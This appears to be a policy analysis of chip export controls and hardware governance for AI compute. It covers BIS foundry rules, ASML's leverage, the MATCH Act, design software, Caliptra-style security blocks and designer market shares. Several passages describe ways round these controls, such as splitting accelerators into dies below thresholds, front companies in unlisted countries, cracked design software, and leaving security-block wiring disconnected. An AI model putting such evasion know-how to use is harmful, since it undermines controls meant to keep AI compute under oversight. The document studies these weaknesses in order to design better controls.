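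The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Besides its data-center provisions, it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the foundry rule. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the foundry provisions reimpose restrictions that "were not being fully enforced".

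The BIS changes do more than restore the old rule. The South Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that foundries can no longer use a transistor count to clear a chip if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in certain countries. These include China and Russia, and BIS has now added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The changes target a scheme in which a Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, splits an accelerator into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit, and orders the pieces from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea.

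The rules for these designers now depend on who owns the company rather than on the size of the chip. A designer with a Chinese parent can't get BIS approval, so its foundry needs a license. An independent start-up in Singapore can apply for approval, but until it succeeds, a foundry can't clear even a small chip by counting its transistors. This is a sensible response to the Sophgo case, in which TSMC misjudged the customer. It also shifts work from the foundry to BIS, which has to vet companies.

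The obvious way around the new provisions is to set up the front company in a country that BIS hasn't listed. Rescinding the worldwide license requirement makes this more attractive, because the presumption doesn't restrict a foundry where a controlled accelerator needs no license. The Commerce Department can still add countries, but it would probably do so only after discovering the diversion. The details may also change, because BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

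### Taiwan, ordinary chips and lost years

American law applies to TSMC, but most of the company's factories are in Taiwan, so a US official who wants to count wafers there or read the customer files needs the Taiwanese government's cooperation. The harshest penalty, cutting TSMC off from American equipment, isn't very credible because it would endanger the supply of nearly every AI chip that American companies use. A fine is a more believable threat, though TSMC might risk one for a large enough customer.

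For now the two governments' interests mostly coincide. The Bureau of Industry and Security groups Taiwan with jurisdictions that have the power or an incentive to make their companies comply. That incentive would weaken if local firms lost a lot of business because of the rules. In South Korea, 이 already reports concern about lost orders for Samsung's foundry and for domestic packagers, six of which, counting Samsung, are on the US list.

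The industry's main complaint is that a threshold at 16/14 nanometers covers many ordinary chips, such as phone processors and those in network equipment, that have nothing to do with training AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, asked BIS to exempt anything with fewer than 10 billion transistors. An exemption would save its members money, but the request isn't unreasonable, because few of these chips would be useful for training a large model. However, somebody could join several dies together, and eight dies of 10 billion transistors have as many as an H100. The association suggested that, if this worried BIS, the exemption could exclude chips that have high-bandwidth memory or can connect directly to other dies.

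Some of the association's smaller requests are stronger. Designers often share a wafer to try out prototypes, and each gets a few hundred dies, far too few for a frontier training run. The association asked BIS to exempt these wafers or, failing that, to set a ceiling of 600 dies or 10 wafers per user in each production run. It also asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep etching and polishing even across the chip. Counting them would make a chip with 28 billion working transistors and 3 billion dummies fail a test it should pass.

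Some duties would take effect much later than others. A foundry can refuse an order today, which limits new supply starting with the wafers in that order. A required circuit takes longer because somebody has to design it, chip designers have to build it into their next products, and those products have to replace the old ones. On the slowest schedule that Ansari cites for on-chip metering, work started at the end of 2026 would lead to wide deployment only in late 2034. Until then, the foundry would be checking new chips for a feature that most chips in use lacked.

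## What leverage does ASML's monopoly give over foundries?

TSMC dominates chip fabrication, but it depends on ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. Samsung and Intel also need the machines for their most advanced chips, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory use them too. A government that controls who gets the machines might also hope to control how foundries use them.

### Why only one firm makes EUV machines

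A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a wafer. The smallest feature it can print is roughly

smallest feature ≈ k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and is often about 0.3. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometers and have an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometers. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometer light and has an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

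Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is very hard to produce. Inside ASML's machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning each droplet into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which led the lithography market in the 1990s, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML took about two decades to do so, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in the company to help pay for development.

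ASML's suppliers make the monopoly harder to break. In Germany, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser, while ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. ASML owns about a quarter of the Zeiss business that makes the optics. A competitor would have to build the machine and also find another company able to polish mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometer. Germany also has a possible veto, since ASML can't finish a machine without Zeiss.

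### Who can stop a shipment?

The Netherlands has the most direct legal power over ASML, because the company needs a Dutch license to ship EUV machines to China or Taiwan. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let a license for a Chinese customer lapse, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

American power over ASML comes from the parts and technology in its machines, and from its American staff. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants without a license. ASML told its US employees to stop serving all customers in China until it had worked out which plants the rule covered. In December 2024 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. American equipment controls have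 barely changed since then, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

Each country therefore runs its own system of export controls. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the Netherlands prohibits EUV exports to China and requires licenses for some of the more advanced DUV machines, while Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, including tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection.

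### From denying machines to directing foundries

All of these controls keep equipment away from Chinese chipmakers. Using ASML to make an allied foundry enforce a rule on AI chips would be a different policy. The Dutch government could license a machine for Taiwan on condition that TSMC checks its customers in a particular way. ASML would write the condition into its sales and service contracts, and TSMC would report on its compliance. If TSMC broke the condition, ASML would have to withhold the next machine, spare parts, software updates or engineers.

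The idea of using ASML to direct foundries is an inference from its position in the supply chain, and nobody seems to have proposed it publicly. The success of the EUV ban on China is only weak evidence that it would work, because denying a machine requires one refusal from ASML, while directing a foundry requires somebody to keep watching what the foundry does, and ASML has no special knowledge of TSMC's customers.

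The United States would also gain little from regulating TSMC through ASML, because the foundry rule already lets it regulate TSMC directly. ASML could only add a penalty for breaking that rule. The Netherlands would gain more, since it has no comparable authority over a Taiwanese company's customers. A coalition that wanted to share control of the foundries among several governments could use Dutch licenses to give Europe a say.

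The closest thing to such a condition is in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill to tighten equipment controls on China. It would block exports to "covered facilities", which include plants of any company that has a joint venture, research agreement or similar arrangement with Huawei, certain other Chinese chipmakers or any Chinese toolmaker. The definition isn't limited to plants in China, so read literally, it could block new machines for a South Korean chipmaker that signed a joint research agreement with Huawei. An ordinary order for chips probably wouldn't count as such an arrangement, and the bill as introduced has no provision requiring allied foundries to check their customers or build governance features into AI chips.

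### Why the leverage is blunt

If ASML refuses to deliver new machines, a foundry can keep using the ones it has. A refusal would limit how fast TSMC can expand or move to a finer process, but it wouldn't reduce current output. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, an option meant for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That would take effect immediately, but a government is unlikely to use it to punish a foundry for failing to check a customer's address.

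Withdrawing service is a more gradual penalty. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing covers the help a chipmaker gets from its supplier after the sale, including installation, calibration, repair, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and troubleshooting. If a plant without this help lost 5 percent of its working machines each month, it would still have 74 percent of them after six months and 54 percent after a year. The real rate would depend on how many spare parts the plant had stored and how much its own engineers could fix. A foundry that expected to lose service would stock up. The bill's drafters worried that Chinese plants would do the same, and the bill requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they give an ally extra time to adopt controls.

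A threat to withhold ASML's machines from TSMC has the same weakness as a threat to cut it off from American tools, because American companies would lose chips. ASML would also lose one of its largest customers. Samsung and Intel could buy the machines instead, which makes the threat a little more believable. But chip designers can't switch foundries quickly, because each design is tied to one manufacturing process. A milder penalty, such as moving TSMC to the back of the queue for the newest machines, would do less damage and be easier to carry out, but TSMC might also find it easier to tolerate.

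Even a well-run penalty could reduce the supply of phone chips instead of AI accelerators. An EUV machine exposes up to 26 by 33 millimeters of the wafer at a time, an area that can hold one large accelerator die or several phone processors. The same machine can print either, so ASML could count exposed wafers but couldn't tell from that count how many became accelerators. If a foundry lost a tenth of its EUV capacity, it would choose which customers to cut, and it might well cut phone chips first because AI customers can pay more.

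ASML's leverage is therefore better suited to slowing a country's whole advanced chip industry than to enforcing a particular rule on AI. It is most credible against a country that the United States and the Netherlands are willing to let fall behind, which helps explain why both have used it on China but not on Taiwan.

### Older machines and other suppliers

Chipmakers can produce fairly advanced chips without EUV, which weakens the leverage ASML gets from its EUV monopoly. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. With these machines, a chipmaker can print one dense layer in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. This method takes longer and ruins more chips, but China's SMIC has used it to make processors for Huawei.

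ASML sells most of the world's immersion machines and Nikon sells nearly all the rest, so a regulator has to bind two firms in two countries. Canon makes simpler "dry" DUV machines, which chipmakers use for the coarser layers.

| Machine | Makers in allied jurisdictions | Sales to China, early December 2026 | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | ASML | Netherlands prohibits them | Countrywide ban |
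| Immersion DUV | ASML, Nikon | Allowed in part, with licenses for more advanced models | Countrywide ban |
| Dry DUV | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Largely allowed, except to restricted plants | Ban on shipments to covered facilities |

### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act mainly aims to turn a partial restriction into a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two mechanisms, one that bans shipping certain equipment to any buyer in China and another that cuts off particular companies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names those companies as Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

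The countrywide ban names immersion machines and also covers other tools that China can't yet make for itself. Under the U.S. Senate text, China would count as able to make a tool only if its production met 75 percent of demand from the restricted countries and advanced chipmakers elsewhere considered the tool at least as good as the market leader's. The countrywide ban exempts foreign-owned chip plants already operating in China, which would protect Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, for example.

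The bill would give allied governments 150 days after enactment to adopt matching controls. American officials would first have to try diplomacy, and the bill describes a negotiated agreement, with "positive incentives", as the best way to align the rules. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country making verifiable progress. If a country still hadn't acted, the Commerce Department would have to directly control exports by that country's companies.

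US jurisdiction could extend to any foreign machine that has American content or contains chips presumed to be made with American technology. Practically every modern machine contains such chips, so ASML couldn't avoid US jurisdiction by replacing its American parts. The Commerce Department could lift its own controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

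Negotiators have since softened the bill. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. This may give Washington more leverage over Chinese plants, because a plant that needs a new permit every year might accept conditions on what it makes, while one that has permanently lost service has no further reason to cooperate. However, the bill's sponsors don't appear to have designed it for this purpose, and inspectors would need access to the plant to check that it was meeting the conditions.

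### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government's main complaint is about who decides on export controls. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week it was lobbying against the bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, who called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who said on November 30, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The outlet belongs to the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in a quarrel between allies, but Dutch news reports describe the same opposition.

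China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026), Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the restrictions could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. China could also punish ASML for complying, because regulations it issued in April allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial.

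ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without the tools China couldn't make its own chips and probably wouldn't be able to for years. Both claims could be true, since a ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers for several years while giving Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market. ASML has a financial reason to stress the second effect, though it may still be right.

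The ban could also make American buyers pay more for memory. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's equipment, so a sudden loss of machines or service would cut their output and push up memory prices during a shortage. Both companies make memory for all kinds of electronics, so a control on machines would again affect much more than AI.

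The MATCH Act was not yet law on December 5, 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the MATCH Act is one of them. Jetten responded by announcing a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December with its original deadlines, the Netherlands and Japan would have until about the end of May 2027 to adopt matching controls, or until late August with an extension.

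## Can design software and licensed circuit blocks carry a mandate?

Unlike ASML, companies that sell chip design software have some say in what goes into a chip, because engineers use their tools to design it. Companies that license ready-made circuit blocks also have some say. A regulator could try to work through either group to get a standard security block into every powerful AI chip.

### From specification to layout

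Chip design software, or electronic design automation (EDA), turns a description of what a chip should do into a file that a foundry can use to manufacture it. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) describe the steps in *EDA Market Primer*. Engineers first write out the circuit's behavior in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code. A synthesis tool translates this into logic gates, which are small groups of transistors from the foundry's library. Place-and-route software then takes two to three months to arrange the gates and draw billions of wires between them. Other tools check that signals arrive on time and that the layout matches the intended circuit and obeys the foundry's rules, which number more than 25,000 for a 3-nanometer process. The whole sequence takes 12 to 24 months.

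A licensed circuit block is a finished design for one part of a chip, such as a processor or a memory interface, that its owner lets other companies copy into their own chips. Global Market Insights (2026) puts the 2025 market share of Arm, the best-known supplier of processor blocks, at more than 40 percent. The five largest suppliers, Arm, Synopsys, Cadence, Rambus and CEVA, together had 71 percent. SemiWiki also lists Imagination Technologies as a supplier of processor blocks for phones. Arm, Synopsys and Rambus sell security blocks, which store keys and check software before it runs.

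### Three vendors, and sometimes one

The three main design software vendors are Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany, which runs its software business from Texas. TrendForce's *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) gives them 32, 30 and 13 percent of the market in 2021. Akimitsu's newer total of 74 percent and HHI of 2,030 would fit shares of 31, 30 and 13 percent. Kundojjala and colleagues put the combined share above 85 percent, but their definition of the market also includes circuit blocks, testing hardware and the simulation company Ansys, which Synopsys bought in July 2025.

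None of these totals reaches 95 percent, and dozens of small companies share the rest. For advanced chips, however, Kundojjala and colleagues count only the three large vendors. At some steps, a single company has nearly the whole market.

| Design step | Leading tool | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the description into gates | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Checking signal timing | Synopsys PrimeTime | over 90% |
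| Checking the layout against the foundry's rules | Siemens Calibre | over 85% |

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass checks by Calibre, Siemens's verification software, before they will manufacture it. A regulator that wanted to add a check to the design process could therefore reach most advanced chips through Siemens alone.

### Putting the requirement in the tool

If governments told design software vendors to require a security block in any chip above a certain performance, a vendor could add a routine to its software that calculates each chip's performance. The routine would multiply the number of arithmetic units by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the clock speed. A chip with 250,000 units that each did two operations per cycle, at two billion cycles per second, would perform 10^15 operations per second. If that exceeded the threshold, the software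 would write the final layout file only when the design contained the approved block.

This test can use better information in design software than at a foundry, because the software works from the high-level description that designers normally keep to themselves. Instead of changing the tool, the vendor could write the requirement into the license contract, with a right to audit the customer. Few customers could leave the vendor. Most tools are now sold by subscription, so a company that stops paying loses access, and one that changes a tool partway through a design has to repeat all the later steps. Kundojjala and colleagues put yearly customer retention for core tools at 95 percent or more.

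The threshold is the weak point because a designer could stay under it by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies, as in the scheme that led BIS to tighten its foundry rule. To catch this, the routine would have to examine the whole package, but a designer could avoid that check by running each die as a separate project.

### Agreeing on a common block

Governments could instead publish a specification for a block and let designers build it into their chips, whichever tools they use. The core of the block would be a root of trust, a small processor whose first instructions are in permanent memory so that nobody can change them after manufacture. It would also hold a secret key, fused into each chip at the factory, that the chip can use to sign messages and prove its identity. At startup, the root of trust would check the firmware's digital signature and run the firmware only if the right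 party had signed it.

A regulator would need to add something to this foundation, such as a counter that adds up the chip's operations and can't run backwards, or a protocol for checking the chip's location. Ansari describes a protocol in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

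The best example of a shared block is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the industry group that hosts the project, explains that anyone can use the design, which is meant for data-center processors, GPUs and storage drives. The four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can outvote the fourth, and no government has a vote. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Intel, Marvell, Cisco and Synopsys among the other members, along with Futurewei, the American research arm of Huawei.

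The circuit block takes up very little silicon. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft post about the latest version, lists the complete system at 1,640,145 gates. At a little over four transistors per gate, that is about 7 million transistors, or 0.01 percent of the number on an H100.

It is much less clear how many AI chips contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without giving a number, and Microsoft has a stake in the project's success. Some of that adoption may be in storage, since Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop the part of version 2.1 that manages keys for encrypted drives. Nvidia supports the project, but that doesn't show that its GPUs use the block, because Nvidia has its own security hardware.

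Caliptra might spread without any law. Soon after its launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought for their data centers. Customers this large can impose a standard by refusing to buy anything else. But they want protection from hackers and from tampered chips and firmware, while a regulator may need protection from the customers themselves. Cloud companies have much less reason to insist on a block that lets a government count their computations.

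*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extending Caliptra, or a similar open design, OpenTitan, into a processor that could verify claims about AI training, starting with how many operations a training run used. Using a well-tested base would save work, but Caliptra's basic function is to identify a chip and check its firmware. Somebody would still have to design the operation counter, connect it to the accelerator and show that it didn't slow training.

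### Why including a block is not enough

A designer could defeat an approved block by leaving out crucial wires or by shipping the chip with a debugging port open, which would let an owner change the block's settings. Even if the wiring is correct, the main firmware could ignore the block's output. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the general point that governance mechanisms work only if the components behind them function and resist attack.

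The standard design checks wouldn't catch these faults. Calibre compares a layout with the intended circuit, so a layout that leaves the security block disconnected passes if the intended circuit does too. The foundry can't reliably catch the problem alone either, so an independent laboratory would have to examine the high-level design and the firmware together.

Caliptra offers a partial model for that laboratory. Outside companies verify the block mathematically, and its developers publish their tests and results. These checks cover only the block, but a regulator would also need proof about each chip that contains it, such as proof that the arithmetic units can't run without a valid license. The laboratory would have to repeat at least some of this work for each new accelerator and firmware version.

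The inspection also has to come early. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a design error found after manufacturing starts costs $50 million to $100 million to correct on a leading-edge process and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. A mandate that applied to nearly finished designs would cause many such delays, so a sensible rule would cover only designs begun after a certain date. The first compliant chips would appear at least a year or two after that date.

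*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which would make the control harder for an owner to bypass. Ten thousand blocks would take up half a percent of an H100's transistors. The paper presents this design as much more secure than an earlier proposal to put an off-switch in firmware. The firmware version would be the fastest to deploy because it uses security hardware that chips already have. Neither version helps if the designer is dishonest, since a designer can easily leave the wires out of the blocks, however many there are.

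Chips that share a circuit block also share its flaws, so anyone who breaks the block in one chip may be able to break it in all of them. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes AI agents that find and reproduce vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and circuit code. Defenders can run such agents too, and an open design lets many defenders look for flaws. But they can't change the circuits in chips that customers already own, so a flaw there could last as long as the hardware.

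### The forty-day restriction of 2025

The United States has already shown that it can quickly impose controls on the software vendors. On May 23, 2025, BIS notified Siemens and Cadence that they needed licenses to supply certain design software to customers in China and to Chinese military users anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) reports that by then a Chinese design company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre.

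BIS could move this fast because it used "is informed" letters, which put a license requirement on a particular company without a public rulemaking. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that BIS had traditionally used the letters to restrict sales to named customers, and that applying them to all of China was new. The letters didn't affect software that customers in China had already installed, but they stopped updates, patches and other services.

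BIS withdrew the restriction on July 2, effective immediately, according to Synopsys. It had lasted 40 days. The letters cited the risk of military use, but Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to delays in China's approval of rare-earth exports, and says that June trade talks in London didn't end it immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) links the withdrawal to a deal in which both countries eased controls on critical technologies.

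A government can therefore make three vendors stop selling within days. Making them check designs would be much harder, because it would take new software, an agreed block and people to test it. The bargaining would also weaken a safety mandate, because chip designers would hesitate to spend two years building in a feature that a trade negotiator might give away in six weeks, and other countries would suspect that the rule had been meant as trade leverage from the start.

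The 40-day ban's cost to the vendors is hard to separate from the cost of other controls. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, and that its managers said customers it couldn't serve were turning to local suppliers. Cadence's Chinese business grew faster than the company had forecast that year, so the ban can't explain the whole decline at Synopsys. But the ban gave Chinese designers another reason not to depend on American tools.

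### What the vendors can't see or control

Old and unlicensed copies are the simplest way around a rule on design software. A subscription can expire, but a copy with its license check removed keeps working, and so does an old version without the required routine. These copies become less useful over time, because foundries and software vendors develop the design kit for each new process together, starting about 24 months before production. A designer with a five-year-old copy would struggle to design for TSMC's newest process, though it might be good enough for an older one.

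Vendors also know more about how customers use their software than about the chips being designed. They record who uses which tool and how much, but the software often runs on the customer's own computers, and a usage log doesn't show whether the project is a phone processor or an AI accelerator. The licensee may also not be the chip's eventual owner, since Broadcom, Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip and GUC hold licenses for chips they help design for large cloud companies.

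A vendor may sell to a blacklisted customer even when it knows who the customer is. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay BIS a $95 million penalty (BIS, 2025). Cadence admitted that it had supplied about $45 million of design hardware, software and technology through an alias to China's National University of Defense Technology, a blacklisted military institution. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus. Cadence later froze sales to the account, then agreed to transfer the account's contracts to another company linked to the university.

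Suppliers of circuit blocks sometimes know more about production than design software companies do. Arm charges some customers a royalty on each chip they make, which gives it a commercial reason to count chips that a company charging for software per engineer lacks. But an AI accelerator doesn't need Arm's processors for its main calculations, and a designer that wants a small control processor can use RISC-V instead. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the basic commands a processor carries out. Anyone can build a RISC-V processor without Arm's permission, and Caliptra itself contains RISC-V cores. A mandate tied to Arm's licenses would push designers toward RISC-V.

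The largest chip designers have the least need for outside security blocks. Nvidia already fuses keys into its GPUs and checks their firmware with its own hardware. A government could order Nvidia to meet a common specification, but that order would bind the chip designer, and the block supplier would have no part in enforcing it. Synopsys would also be an awkward choice to enforce rules on Nvidia's designs, since Nvidia invested $2 billion in it in December 2025, according to ABI Research.

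AI may weaken the vendors' position further. IT之家 (2026), in *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that many people expect AI to replace some traditional design software. Synopsys is responding by building AI into its own tools. It announced a specialized model with OpenAI on September 30, 2026, and is looking for Chinese AI companies to help it make similar tools for customers in China. If AI makes good design software cheap to develop, more companies will be able to sell it, and a rule on three vendors will cover fewer chips.

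## Is binding Nvidia enough to bind AI chip design?

Unlike sellers of design software, the company that designs an accelerator decides which circuits go into the chip, writes the firmware and usually keeps supplying updates after the sale. A government could bind Nvidia, by far the largest designer, with a single order. That order would cover more than four-fifths of spending on AI chips, but only a little over 60 percent of their computing power and about half of the chips.

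### Money, chips and computing power

Nvidia took in $111 billion from AI computing products between February and October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google spent an estimated $12 billion on TPUs in the whole of 2025. Amazon added about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year at roughly $4,000 each, or $4.4 billion. Nvidia accounts for 87 percent of the three-company total, even though its figure covers only nine months. Using a full year of Nvidia's revenue would raise that share, though including AMD and Huawei would lower it.

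Nvidia's lead is much smaller when measured by number of chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that through October 2025 the company shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.4 million of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. Google doesn't disclose its volumes, but Epoch AI's estimates of prices and spending imply 3 to 6 million TPUs over 2024 and 2025. Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 and perhaps as many as a million older ones, and Huawei made a little over a million accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's share of the total is 48 to 59 percent, excluding AMD's chips.

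Some of these chips are far more powerful than others, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's data, puts Nvidia's share at over 60 percent on this measure.

The gap between the revenue share and the computing share comes from prices. The table uses Epoch AI's price estimates.

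| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2025) | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia Blackwell B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |

On paper, Google pays about a third as much as a Blackwell buyer for the same computing power. Most of the difference is profit margin. A B200 costs around $6,400 to make and a TPU v7 around $5,000, but Nvidia's gross margin on GPUs is about 75 percent, while the TPU price is only what Google pays its supplier, the American chip company Broadcom. Measuring market share by spending therefore makes Nvidia look too large, while counting chips makes it look too small because many of its rivals' chips are weak.

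### How many designers make 80, 90 or 95 percent?

Nvidia's chips alone provide well under 80 percent of AI computing power. Google's TPUs come next, with roughly 19 percent of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and TPUs provide around three quarters of that. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 930,000 H100s, or just under 5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives for all sales up to the end of 2025.

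If Huawei had about 6 percent of computing power, the same as its share of chips in 2025, AMD had at most a tenth. AMD's position probably hasn't improved much since. In August, Morgan (2026) suggested in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* that AMD might not be taking any AI-system business from Nvidia.

| Share of computing power to cover | Designers to bind | Which ones |
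|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 or 3 | Nvidia and Google, perhaps Amazon |
| 90% | probably 4 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD |
| 95% | 5 | the same four and Huawei |

Allied jurisdictions can't bind Huawei, so the 95 percent target is out of their reach at this layer.

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have their own accelerators, which Epoch AI's sales figures leave out. These were probably a small part of the market in 2025. Broadcom earned about $13 billion from custom accelerators that year, with around $12 billion coming from Google and about $1 billion from Meta and all other customers. Epoch AI also finds that every hyperscaler except Google still relies mainly on Nvidia. OpenAI is developing its chip with Broadcom too, and the bank HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78 percent in 2026 as such projects grew.

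The trend since 2023 is harder to establish. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so they overstate Nvidia's share in 2023. Nvidia may well have passed 80 percent by itself that year, which would mean the number of designers needed to reach 80 percent has since risen from one to two or three. Revenue gives little sign that Nvidia's position has declined rapidly. Its AI computing sales were about 14 times Google's TPU spending in 2024, and about 12 times in 2025 if Nvidia's first three quarters are scaled up to a full year.

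Google's share of new AI computing power grew in 2026. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. The total computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Extending that trend gives total sales of roughly 9.5 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. TPUs would then have risen from about an eighth of new computing power to a fifth in three months, though the timing of deliveries may explain part of the increase.

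### Who is the designer of a custom accelerator?

Nvidia designs its GPUs, orders them from TSMC and sells them under its own name, so it is clear whom to regulate. Custom accelerators usually involve two companies. Google designs the high-level architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs and so does more of the work itself, but it still partners with Marvell and Alchip. Taiwan's MediaTek competes for the same kind of work.

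A law that placed duties on "the designer" without defining the term would let Google and Broadcom each argue that it meant the other. BIS avoided this problem in its foundry rule by putting Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom on its list of approved designers. That works for a list of trusted companies, but a mandate must specify which company is liable for fines.

Whether a rule should bind Broadcom or Google depends on the duty. Broadcom is the better target for limiting or reporting volumes, because it places the orders and knows how many chips come back. A governance feature has to fit the chip's architecture and firmware, which are mainly Google's responsibility for the TPU. One workable rule would define the designer as whoever holds the key that signs the firmware, and place a separate reporting duty on whoever orders the wafers.

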